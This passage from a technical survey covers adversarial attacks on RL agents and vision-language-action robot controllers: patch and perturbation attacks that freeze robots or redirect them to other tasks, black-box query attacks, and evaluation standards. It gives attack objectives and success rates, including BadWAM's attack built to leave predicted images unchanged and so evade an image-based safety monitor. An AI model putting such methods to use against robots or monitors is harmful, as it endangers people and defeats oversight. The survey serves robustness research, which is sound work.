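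The theorem is more useful as a guide to training. Time-Discounted Robust Training adds a penalty to PPO for the largest change in action probabilities that a perturbation could cause, and multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^t$. Because the penalty shrinks over time, the agent learns to keep its action probabilities stable early in an episode and has more freedom later. SA-PPO, an older defence by Zhang and colleagues, applies the same kind of penalty equally at all times.

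Both defences worked well on most tasks. The strongest attack on an undefended agent earned 4,505 on window closing, but only 482 against the time-discounted defence and 485 against SA-PPO. Training an agent against a return-minimising attacker gave it almost no protection (4,270), presumably because that attacker had a different goal.

Discounting mainly helps the agent perform its own task better. Without an attack, its return was on average 28.2% higher than SA-PPO's. Two tasks with gains above 80% account for much of this average, and the median gain was about 13%.

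The defence failed on one task. Agents trained to open a drawer still closed it under attack, with an attack reward of 4,860, compared with 4,760 for undefended agents. SA-PPO reduced this reward to 4, but SA-PPO agents earned a return of only 2,156 on drawer opening, less than half that of an undefended agent. Yamabe and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with each defence, and none produced an agent that could both open the drawer well and resist the attack.

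## Robot controllers built on vision-language models

Most of the agents discussed so far had learned one task, so an attacker who wanted a different behaviour had to specify it with a second policy, a reward or demonstrations. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can already perform many tasks, and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" determines which one. An attacker may therefore only need to make the model act as if it had received a different instruction.

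### From an image to a movement

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, that has been further trained on recorded robot movements. An image encoder converts the camera image into feature vectors, and a projection layer puts these into the same form as the words of the instruction. The language model processes both and produces the next movement. For a robot arm, a movement is usually seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

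The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes several ways to produce these numbers. OpenVLA, the model researchers attack most often, outputs them as tokens, as a language model does with words. Each token stands for a small range of values. Other models use diffusion or flow matching, which start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several passes.

Many models predict an action chunk, a series of future moves, from a single image. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model processes another image. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, predicts eight moves at a time and makes 20 moves a second, so it needs a new image only every 0.4 seconds.

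### What changes for an attacker

To induce a movement in a token-based model, the attacker has to induce a whole sequence of tokens $z_1^\dagger, \dots, z_M^\dagger$. The usual loss adds up the cross-entropy for each one:

$$L(\hat s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p\big(z_j^\dagger \mid z_1^\dagger, \dots, z_{j-1}^\dagger, \hat s, c\big)$$

Here $\hat s$ is the altered image and $c$ is the user's instruction. If each of seven tokens is correct 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones were, all seven are correct only about 70% of the time. A token close to the target may be good enough, because neighbouring tokens stand for almost the same movement, but this loss treats it like any other wrong token. When a model outputs continuous numbers, the attacker can apply the usual squared-distance loss to the whole chunk.

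When a controller outputs actions in chunks, each altered image affects several moves. *SilentDrift* (2026), a paper on behaviour hidden in a model during training, explains that errors add up within a chunk because the robot gets no visual feedback until the chunk ends. If each of eight moves takes the gripper 5 millimetres too far left, it is 4 centimetres off course before the next image. The attacker also has to wait for that image, so they can't correct a failed attempt halfway through a chunk.

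The attacker also often doesn't know how the user will phrase the instruction, and a perturbation that works with one wording may fail with another.

Many attacks on VLA models use a patch, a small area of the image where the attacker can change the pixels by any amount. The budget then limits the patch's area rather than the size of each change. A digital patch changes only the observation, but a printed patch changes the scene, so it is not strictly a state-space attack.

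### Attacks that make the robot fail

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four main test sets (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) contain ten tasks each. Many papers use "attack success rate" to mean the percentage of tasks the robot fails.

An early study, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), introduced patches that push the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones. Later papers use its attacks as baselines. One of these attacks makes OpenVLA fail every LIBERO task, but in *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) needed about 15 hours on a powerful GPU to compute a single patch for it.

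Their own attack, ADVLA, runs PGD on each new image to make its features as different as possible from those of the original. Each iteration takes about 0.06 seconds. The attacker needs the weights of the image encoder and projection layer, but not those of the language model. One version changes only the tenth of the image that receives the most attention from the encoder. The table gives OpenVLA's average failure rate over the four test sets, with 500 trials in each. Without an attack, the rate was 23.5%.

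| Budget | Iterations | Random noise | ADVLA, whole image | ADVLA, attended regions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.3% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 25.2% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 25.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.9% | 100% | 100% |

The attack was almost as effective when the perturbation was confined to a tenth of the image. Random noise had hardly any effect at any budget, as with the Atari agents. Because the number of iterations grew with the budget, the table doesn't show how much each contributed, except at 4/255, where two more iterations removed the last successes.

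The regions that receive the most attention mostly show the robot's own arm. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *VLA-Hijack*. They argue that a VLA model has to locate the arm in the image before it can plan a movement, whatever form its actions take. Their patch weakens the features of the real arm and imitates those of a robot arm, so the model plans from the wrong position. Since the patch is optimized without using the model's actions, one computed on one model might work on others.

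Fu and colleagues used the OpenVLA model for the Spatial tasks to compute a patch covering 5% of the image, then tested the patch on 11 other models. These were the other three OpenVLA models and four each of UniVLA and CronusVLA, which represent actions differently. The table shows the average failure rate for each type of model.

| Models tested | No attack | Random noise | Picture of a robot arm | Best earlier patch | VLA-Hijack |
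|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (3) | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA (4) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA (4) | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |
| All 11 | 12.7% | 15.1% | 19.6% | 37.5% | 61.6% |

The overall figure of 61.6% combines very different results for OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. Transfer between OpenVLA models is easy, and the earlier patch also achieved it. The main advance is on UniVLA, although one of its four models failed only 25% of the time. CronusVLA, which uses several video frames, mostly withstood the patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also describes a patch intended to work on many models, but that patch targets the internal features just before the model outputs its actions.

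#### Models that also predict future images

A world-action model learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Some researchers hope to use the predicted images as a safety check. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether such models resist attack. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, so it estimates a gradient by comparing the model's outputs for slightly different versions of each image. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, and the attack uses 17 queries per image.

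The "action-only" attack maximises the change in the predicted action chunk. A second attack also tries to leave the predicted images unchanged:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\; D_{\text{act}}(\hat s, s) - \lambda\, D_{\text{img}}(\hat s, s)$$

$D_{\text{act}}$ and $D_{\text{img}}$ measure how far the actions and the predicted images move, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two measures. The table gives task success on LIBERO, over 800 episodes per result in the main tests.

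| Model | No attack | Random noise | Action-only attack | Attack with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only actions | 96.5% | – | 43.1% | – |
| Predicts images and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Predicts images first, then actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

The largest drop, from 96.5% to 43.1%, was in a model that learned with the help of video prediction but generates no future images while controlling the robot. On the other two models, random noise alone caused nearly three quarters of the damage. These models are therefore much more fragile than OpenVLA, which was hardly affected by noise of about the same size. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, the action-only attack lowered success by only 7 to 18 percentage points.

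The second attack was almost as damaging on LIBERO, with success rates of 63.0% and 67.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor should not rely on the predicted images alone. However, in their direct comparison, the second attack shifted those images only about 7% less than the first, which is weak evidence that a monitor would miss it. The search took about 30 seconds with 32 queries per image, partly because the program was also collecting statistics. This is too slow for a moving robot, though a simulator can be paused during the search.

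#### Altering the instruction as well

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, attacked OpenVLA through its images, its instructions and both together. Their combined attack tries to change how similar the features of each image region are to those of each word in the instruction. They report failure rates above 60% for every category of attack, but individual attacks varied widely. An unrestricted search for harmful changes to the wording caused failure 79% of the time, compared with 40% for making spatial terms vaguer, such as replacing "between" with "near".

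Some of these failures are weak evidence of a flaw in the model. If the attacker replaces an object's name with "it" or changes "red" to "blue", even a perfect robot may no longer know what the user wants. An attack that alters only the image avoids this problem, because the instruction still describes the task correctly.

#### Damage that outlasts the patch

An attack can make a robot fail without lasting the whole episode. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT on the Long tasks, then removed the patch and let the robot continue with clean images. When the attack lasted five chunks (two seconds), the robot could still complete the task in only 36.2% of 69 episodes.

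Errors of the same size in random directions did less damage. The robot could still finish 89.9% of the time when the direction changed with each chunk, and 87.0% when it stayed the same throughout the episode. A patch with random content left 95.7% of episodes recoverable. The size of the errors therefore doesn't explain the damage. The attack led the robot into situations from which it was unusually hard to recover, even though the patch was not designed to account for later steps.

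### Attacks that choose what the robot does

A failed task, like a low return, is weak evidence that the attacker controlled the robot's behaviour. Tests that measure whether the robot did what the attacker chose give stronger evidence.

#### Making the robot stop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, try to make the robot ignore its instructions and stand still. This requires inducing a single token, which either means "do nothing" or ends the sequence of actions. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know the user's instruction, so the altered image has to work with many wordings:

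$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)}\; \max_{c_1, \dots, c_{20}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} -\log p(\text{stop} \mid \hat s, c_i)$$

The attack starts with 20 instructions. The maximisation step replaces words with synonyms to find the wordings that best resist the attack, and the minimisation step uses PGD to find an image that stops the robot despite those wordings. The two steps alternate, so the image is repeatedly optimised against harder wordings. The table gives the percentage of images that made each model freeze at a budget of 4/255 when Wang and colleagues tested them with the original LIBERO instructions.

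| Model | Random noise | PGD, one wording | PGD, 20 wordings | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from using 20 wordings. The min-max search adds only 2 to 3 percentage points on the first two models and 11 on π0. One reason may be that some of the harder wordings are nonsense no user would say, such as "put the bowl on the see cable car" in place of "put the bowl on the scale".

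Wang and colleagues scored single images from LIBERO, not complete episodes. They argue that freezing should last because a robot that doesn't move keeps the same view, so the perturbation should keep working. Stopping is unusually easy to induce because the attacker wants the same action in every situation and doesn't need new perturbations for changing views.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured control over whole episodes. They used an image generator to design patches that look like ordinary pictures and induce one fixed action, such as standing still. The failure rates alone would overstate how precisely the patches controlled the robot. With access to the weights, the attack made OpenVLA fail every task, but only 82.0% of time steps matched the chosen action. Without the weights, the attack needed about 205,000 queries per patch, and it made OpenVLA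 fail 86.0% of tasks, with 67.3% of time steps matching. An unattacked robot matched the chosen action 25.0% of the time.

#### Making the robot do a different task

Some VLA models write out a plan or mark the object to grasp before they output an action. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reasoning matters by combining the instruction for one task with the reasoning for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. In two other models, the instruction and the reasoning had roughly equal influence.

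One attack uses a patch to change both the robot's reasoning and its actions, so a robot asked for an apple might hand over a knife. Ye, Chen and colleagues later tested it on InstructVLA, a model that reasons before acting, in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026). The robot completed the attacker's task in 64.0% of episodes, compared with 8.8% when the attack targeted only the actions and 11.2% when it targeted only the reasoning.

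Ye and colleagues note that such attacks usually aim to reproduce actions recorded while the robot performed the target task. Like a fixed target policy, these actions may be useless once the robot leaves the recorded route. In one scene, three perturbations reproduced the recorded actions better than the new attack did, but all three failed when the robot ran.

Their method, TRACO, repeatedly runs the robot under the current perturbation and records where it goes. At selected points, it gives the same model the clean image and the attacker's instruction, and uses the resulting action as the new target:

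$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(\pi(s+\delta,\, c_{\text{user}}),\; \pi(s,\, c_{\text{attacker}})\big)$$

The model itself thus supplies the behaviour the attacker wants. While the attacker is preparing the perturbation, the chosen action depends on the situation, as in adaptive action induction, but the finished perturbation is the same for every image.

The evaluation covered five models on LIBERO, with five pairs of tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task while still receiving the user's instruction. Each result in the table is an average over 1,250 episodes.

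| Perturbation | Object layouts | Random noise | Recorded targets | TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 8/255 | Used to prepare the attack | 0.1% | 46.9% | 85.2% |
| Whole image, 8/255 | New | 0% | 43.2% | 75.9% |
| Patch, 3.5% of the image | Used to prepare the attack | 0% | 46.6% | 53.5% |
| Patch, 3.5% of the image | New | 0% | 46.2% | 50.6% |

This is the strongest evidence that an attacker can choose what a VLA model does, because the robot had to carry out a complete, different task. It almost never did so under random noise. Success varied between models. On new layouts, the whole-image attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on one model but only 45.2% on FAST, which outputs tokens.

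Updating the targets raised one model's success rate on familiar layouts from 43.6% to 58.4%. Concentrating on the point where the robot got stuck, while preserving its earlier progress, raised it to 89.2%, probably because a single missed grasp can make the whole task fail.

The attack needs the model's weights, about 50 practice episodes and a new perturbation for each pair of tasks. It also transfers poorly. Patches for InstructVLA worked at most 12% of the time on a version of that model that doesn't reason first. Rewording the user's instruction cut the success rate of the combined TRAP and TRACO patch from 72.8% to 19.6%, but hardly affected the whole-image attack on LIBERO. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that an attacker can also redirect a robot by making small changes to the instruction itself.

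The evidence for disruption is broader than the evidence for redirection. Attackers have disrupted controllers without having the model's weights, and patches have worked on models with a different design, whereas the best redirection results depend on full access to one model.

### Tests on physical robots

All the results so far come from simulators. FreezeVLA, ADVLA, VLA-Hijack and BadWAM include no physical tests. Li and colleagues decided against such tests because an attack designed to cause failures could make a robot hit people or damage equipment.

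*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the largest physical test, which measured disruption. The test placed an 18-centimetre printed patch in front of a robot arm running OpenVLA. Across 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. But the baseline had no patch, so the presence of an unfamiliar object may explain part of the effect. In Han and colleagues' simulations, a harmless patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

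*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made without access to a real robot's model caused the robot to fail every task tested, though the paper describes this test as qualitative. It also explains that physical attacks are harder because a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly cancel the errors a patch causes.

Two physical tests show a robot behaving as the attacker chose. In one, Han and colleagues put a printed patch in view of an arm that was placing bread in a basket, and the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is strong evidence that the patch caused the failure, but they give no success rate.

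Ye and colleagues asked a robot arm to pick up a toy bee and used a printed patch to make it pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials. With the TRACO patch and the same instruction, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch based on recorded targets. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two patches, and TRACO's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

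## Measuring the strength of an attack

The strength of an attack is the damage it does relative to what the test lets the attacker do. An attack that halves the agent's return by perturbing every observation is weaker than one that halves it by perturbing a quarter of them. Tests differ in what they let the attacker do and in what damage they measure, so a claim that one attack is stronger than another means little unless both are specified.

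### Perturbation size and timing

An attack is usually limited by a perturbation budget, whose meaning depends on the units. Suppose a robot measures its position in metres and a joint angle in radians, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 in normal use. A maximum-norm budget of 0.05 may apply to these raw readings or to normalised readings, which have been divided by their standard deviations.

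| Budget of 0.05 applies to | Largest change in position | Largest change in angle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 0.05 m (2.5% of a standard deviation) | 0.05 rad (50%) |
| Normalised readings | 0.1 m (5%) | 0.005 rad (5%) |

No single factor converts the raw budget into the normalised one, because each reading has its own standard deviation. If an engineer recorded the position in millimetres instead of metres, the raw budget would allow a shift of only 0.05 millimetres, while the normalised budget would still allow 10 centimetres.

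*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* sets its budgets in raw units, from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.2 for other simulated cars and drones. Zhang and colleagues' budget of 0.075 for the hopper applies to normalised readings, so a reader can't tell from the budgets alone which attacker had more freedom.

Comparing perturbations measured in different norms also requires care. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) shows Pong perturbations with a maximum norm of 0.03 next to others with a Euclidean norm of 2.4. Changing all 28,224 numbers in the observation by 0.03 gives a Euclidean norm of about 5. The Euclidean budget of 2.4 therefore allows less than half as much change overall, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

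A test may also limit how many time steps the attacker perturbs, or the total perturbation over an episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit $B$ on the total:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

With a budget of $B = 1$, the attacker can make one perturbation of size 1 or 100 of size 0.1. The attack saves this budget for moments when it can induce an action with a much lower $Q$ value than the agent's own choice.

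### Knowledge and computation

An attacker without the agent's weights can estimate a gradient by querying the agent. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what this costs. Their finite-difference attack changes one pixel at a time, up and then down by a small amount $h$, and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s + h e_i) - L(s - h e_i)}{2h}$$

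Here $e_i$ is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel takes two queries, so an image of 84 by 84 pixels takes 14,112. A version that needs fewer queries starts with a random sample of pixels, keeps those with large gradients, tests their neighbours and repeats. It works because influential pixels tend to lie next to each other.

The attacked agent was a DQN agent in the driving simulator TORCS, and the attack budget was 0.05. The table gives the agent's return over the first 500 images.

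| Attack | Queries per image | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 571 |
| Random noise | 0 | 582 |
| FGSM with the agent's weights | – | 6 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 0 | 45 |
| Finite differences, every pixel | 14,112 | 12 |
| Finite differences, 10 rounds of sampling | 1,233 | 221 |
| Finite differences, 20 rounds | 2,042 | 90 |
| Finite differences, 40 rounds | 3,513 | 43 |

A larger perturbation can partly replace queries. With the perturbation budget doubled to 0.1, ten rounds of sampling cut the return to 22, so the increase made up for most of the missing queries. Pan and colleagues also reduced the number of queries by estimating gradients on only the first ten images and adding one fixed perturbation to all later images. The return was 9, with about 141,000 queries instead of the 7 million needed to treat 500 images separately.

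Inkawhich and colleagues allow the attacker even less. The attacker can alter the images but can neither query the agent nor play the game, and can only eavesdrop while the agent plays. What the attacker learns depends on what it overhears:

- If it receives only the images, it trains a network to predict the next image.
- If it also receives the rewards, it trains a network to predict how much reward the agent will collect.
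- If it receives the images and the actions, it trains a network to imitate the agent.

The attacker then computes perturbations on this network and uses them against the agent. In four Atari games, the imitators did about as much damage as surrogate agents trained in the game. The reward predictors generally needed larger perturbations, and the image predictors were usually the weakest. But in Breakout, where each image largely determines the next, predicting images worked about as well as imitation.

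In these tests, more computation did not make up for what the attacker didn't know. An iterative attack with momentum did no better than a single-step attack. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that iterating fits the perturbation too closely to the attacker's own network.

The demonstration-guided attack needs no queries either. It starts from 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely, and from a practice environment in which the attacker trains its own agent. One network learns to tell the states in the recordings from those that the attacker's agent visits, and gives high scores to states that the safe controller seems to avoid. Another learns to predict the next observation. With $\hat c$ for the score, $f$ for the prediction and $\pi_{\text{own}}$ for the attacker's agent, the attacker uses 25 iterations of PGD to solve

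$$\max_{\delta}\; \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t,\, \pi_{\text{own}}(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big)$$

The recordings can come from a different controller that performs the same task as the target. In 33 tests, the median ratio of the damage done using such recordings to the damage done using the target's own recordings was 1.03.

| Attack | Agent's weights | Queries to the agent | Practice environment | Recordings |
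|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finite differences | No | Yes | No | No |
| Behavior Imitation Attack | No | Yes | Yes | Target behaviour |
| Snooping | No | No | No | Agent's own play |
| Demonstration-guided | No | No | Yes | Safe behaviour |

### Measures of damage

Lost return is the most common measure of damage. Expressing it as a percentage of the normal return can mislead, because the zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary. For example, a Pong agent that falls from 21 to −21 has lost 200% of its score. Dividing the loss by the difference between the normal return and the lowest possible return avoids this problem. Inkawhich and colleagues instead compare the agent's score with that of a policy that acts at random. An attack that pushes the agent below the random policy's score has done more than remove its skill.

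When the attacker wants a particular action, the natural measure is how often the agent takes it. This measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks that were compared by lost reward. Suppose an attacker wants a warehouse robot to turn left. The robot makes 100 moves. It earns 1 point for each move forward and 0.8 for each left turn, which is a slower route, and it loses 1 point for each stop.

| Attack | Forward | Left | Stop | Return | Lost return | Chosen action taken |
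|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 0 | 98 | – | 10% |
| A | 10 | 90 | 0 | 82 | 16 | 90% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | −6 | 104 | 30% |

Attack B lowers the return more than six times as much as attack A, but A controls the robot far better. Without an attack, the robot turns left 10% of the time. A raises that rate by 80 percentage points and B by 20.

The same correction applies to the rate at which an agent reaches a chosen state and the rate at which it fails its task, because both can be well above zero without an attack. Measuring how often an agent reaches a state also requires defining how close counts as reaching it, and a loose definition makes an attack look stronger.

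#### When return and safety move in different directions

Agents trained under a safety constraint aim to earn a high reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of time steps above a speed limit, below a threshold. An attack can make such an agent more dangerous without lowering its return.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two separately. They call an attack effective if it raises the team's safety cost, and "stealthy" if the team's average reward does not fall. Their MinMax Attack chooses harmful actions for the agents it misleads, on the assumption that their teammates will try to limit the harm:

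$$a_M^\dagger = \arg\max_{a_M}\; \min_{v}\; Q_c(s,\, a_M,\, a_U + v)$$

$Q_c$ estimates the future safety cost, $a_M$ denotes the misled agents' actions, and $a_U + v$ denotes their teammates' usual actions plus a small correction. PGD then searches for observations that induce the chosen actions. A second version replaces $Q_c$ with an estimate of the future reward.

The table gives reward and safety cost for teams of six agents that control simulated robot hands. The attacker misled three agents with a budget of 0.06.

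| Training method | No attack | Random noise | MAD | MinMax, cost version | MinMax, reward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 615 / 0 | 627 / 21.4 | 653 / 12.9 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7.2 | 610 / 8.1 | 626 / 16.2 | 635 / 26.3 | 661 / 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 26.9 | 502 / 46.9 | 532 / 39.7 | 552 / 46.8 | 586 / 50.1 |
| MACPO | 526 / 66.1 | 497 / 128.8 | 507 / 97.6 | 538 / 129.8 | 567 / 122.5 |

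Every team's reward rose under the MinMax Attack, so someone who measured only reward would conclude that the attack had helped them. Reward probably rose because the attack pushed the teams past a safety constraint that had been limiting it.

The noise column shows that, for the last two training methods, the calculated attack was little more dangerous than random noise. On MACPO, noise raised the safety cost to 128.8 and the strongest attack raised it to 129.8, a difference far smaller than the reported spread of more than 40. Zhu and colleagues leave noise out of the ranking because it lowered the reward, but the reward fell by only 5%. For these teams, the attack's main advantage over noise was that it preserved the reward. On MAPPO-Lag and WCMASAC, the attack was much more dangerous than noise.

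Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost. The limit is proportional to the budget and to the square of the number of misled agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. The measured growth was slower. On MAPPO-Lag, the cost rose from 8.3 with one misled agent to 21.4 with three.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* also found that an attack on a single agent can greatly increase safety violations with little loss of return. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of speeding violations per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

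Total safety cost can also understate an attack's strength, because an agent that crashes early has less time to break the rules. As the attack budget for a simulated drone rose from 0.01 to 0.2, violations per time step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger budgets, these early endings reduced the total cost. In a later test on a physical robot, the researchers solved this problem by counting every time step after a crash as a violation.

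### What a sound test needs

#### Noise with the same budget

A random noise baseline shows whether an agent is fragile to any small perturbation, not just to the attack. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small random noise badly hurt their Atari agents, perhaps because the agents had trained only on the games' clean images. The researchers therefore trained new agents with noise before testing any attack.

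Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ is typically only 58% as large, in Euclidean norm, as an FGSM perturbation, which changes every number by the full $\epsilon$. A comparison of FGSM with random noise is therefore fairer if it also includes noise that changes each number by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.

The demonstration-guided attack was compared with both kinds of baseline and did more damage than either in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. On one drone task with a budget of 0.1, however, it caused an average safety cost of 65.6, while uniform noise caused 128.8 in a smaller set of episodes. The unattacked drone's cost was zero, so without the noise baseline the attack would have looked successful.

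The physical test gives clearer evidence. A small wheeled robot drove around an indoor track while the attack altered the encoded camera image and speed readings that its controller received. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, in none of five under uniform noise with the same budget, and in none of 20 without an attack. If noise and the attack were equally harmful, a split this extreme would occur in about one in 2,000 experiments. The attacker altered numbers inside the robot's software, so the test does not show that an object placed in front of the camera could have the same effect.

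#### Curves over budgets and iterations

Testing attacks at a single budget can miss a difference between them, because the budget may be too small for either to work or so large that both reduce the return to its minimum. Testing several budgets avoids this and also provides a check on each attack. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so the best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. If the measured damage falls, the attack either fails to find better perturbations or optimizes something other than what the test measures.

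Zhu and colleagues' curves fail this check. With two or three misled agents, their attacks did the most damage at a budget of about 0.06 and less at some larger budgets, so these results underestimate what an attacker could do.

Plotting an attack's effect against the number of iterations shows whether it has run for long enough. When Zhu and colleagues raised the iterations in their attack's three loops from 1, 5 and 5 to 5, 10 and 10, the safety cost on MACPO rose from 119.4 to 126.4. Raising them again to 10, 15 and 15 gave 125.7, so more iterations of the same method would probably add little. At the smaller budget, Pan and colleagues' sampling attack had not levelled off after 40 rounds, since estimating the gradient at every pixel reduced the return further, from 43 to 12.

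An attack that has levelled off may be stuck at a poor local maximum rather than near the worst case, so a test also needs restarts. For a learned attacker, a restart means training it again with new random weights and different settings. Sun and colleagues trained 216 attackers on Walker2d, and only one was highly effective.

#### Several agents and several attacks

Besides restarting an attack to see how much its result varies by chance, it helps to test it on several trained agents, because two agents with the same algorithm and task can have quite different weaknesses. On one simulated car task with a budget of 0.1, the demonstration-guided attack caused an average safety cost of 58.5 against the main agent, but only 4.9 and 0 against two other independently trained agents. When the attack used recordings from another agent, these two costs rose to 102.4 and 129.8, which showed that both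 agents were vulnerable.

The last requirement is to run many attacks on each agent and report the worst result, because an agent may resist one method and not another. Knowing more about the agent doesn't always make an attack stronger. On a simulated cheetah with a budget of 0.005, Pan and colleagues' FGSM attack reduced the return from 8,257 to 3,448 when it used the agent's own weights, but to 2,150 when it used a surrogate's.

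Averages over attacks hide the worst case. Sun and colleagues tested an Ant agent that had trained to resist perturbations:

| Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 2,855 |

The average suggests an agent that mostly works, but an attacker would choose PA-AD.

Running many attacks takes time, and each has settings to tune. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the choice of attack for agents that use a learned model of their environment. It searches through possible attacks with a fixed amount of computation, using earlier results to decide what to try next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of agent, notes that how robust a model appears can depend strongly on the test procedure.

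Choosing the worst of many results also introduces a bias. If 100 equally good attacks each run for a few episodes, one will look strongest by luck. Picking the attack on one set of episodes and measuring its damage on another avoids this bias.

#### A benchmark against these standards

The benchmark RoAd-RL, by Mohan and colleagues, tests 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, each for 600 episodes spread over five budgets and three random seeds. This is more systematic than most earlier work, but it does not meet all the standards above. The seeds vary the episodes but not the agent's training, so the results for each combination of task and algorithm come from a single trained agent. The results also include no noise attack and no curve over iterations.

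RoAd-RL summarises each curve by its area relative to that of the unattacked agent:

$$\frac{\int_0^{0.05} R(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon}{0.05\, R(0)}$$

Two agents that would need very different precautions can both score about 0.8. One might lose 20% of its return at every budget, while the other loses nothing up to a budget of 0.04 and everything beyond it.

The results show why one attack isn't enough. JSMA, which here changes two readings per iteration, was the weakest attack on the DQN agent in LunarLander, where the agent scored 0.920 under it. The SAC agent scored 0.802 under JSMA, which hurt it much more than FGSM did but less than PGD.

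These figures do not show whether SAC is more vulnerable than DQN, because the benchmark limits perturbations by the maximum norm for discrete actions (DQN) and by the Euclidean norm for continuous ones (SAC). If an attacker changes all eight readings equally, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.05 in each reading under the maximum norm, but only 0.018 under the Euclidean norm. The SAC agent lost more under PGD than the DQN agent did, even though its attacker faced the tighter limit.

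Some defences did more harm than the attacks. The SAC agent on the highway kept its full return under every attack, but kept only about 30% of it when a filter clipped unusual readings. A test of a defence should therefore include episodes without an attack.

### Bounds on the worst case

An attack that fails does not show that an agent is safe. Let $J(\nu)$ be the agent's expected return under attacker $\nu$. The worst case is the minimum of $J$ over all permitted attackers, and every attack that someone actually runs is one of those attackers. Its result can therefore equal the minimum or lie above it, but never below:

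$$\underline{R} \;\le\; \min_{\nu} J(\nu) \;\le\; J(\nu_{\text{tested}})$$

The return measured under an attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return, apart from sampling error. For the Ant agent, the learned attacker gave an upper bound of 2,511, and PA-AD then lowered the bound to −1,296. The lower bound $\underline{R}$ has to come from a proof.

Sun and colleagues define a standard for an attack's objective. An attack has an "optimal formulation" if, for every environment, agent and budget, every perfect solution to its objective is also a most damaging attack on the return. If $H_\epsilon^{\text{attack}}$ is the set of those solutions, the condition is

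$$H_\epsilon^{\text{attack}} \subseteq \{\nu : \nu \text{ minimises the agent's expected return from every state}\}$$

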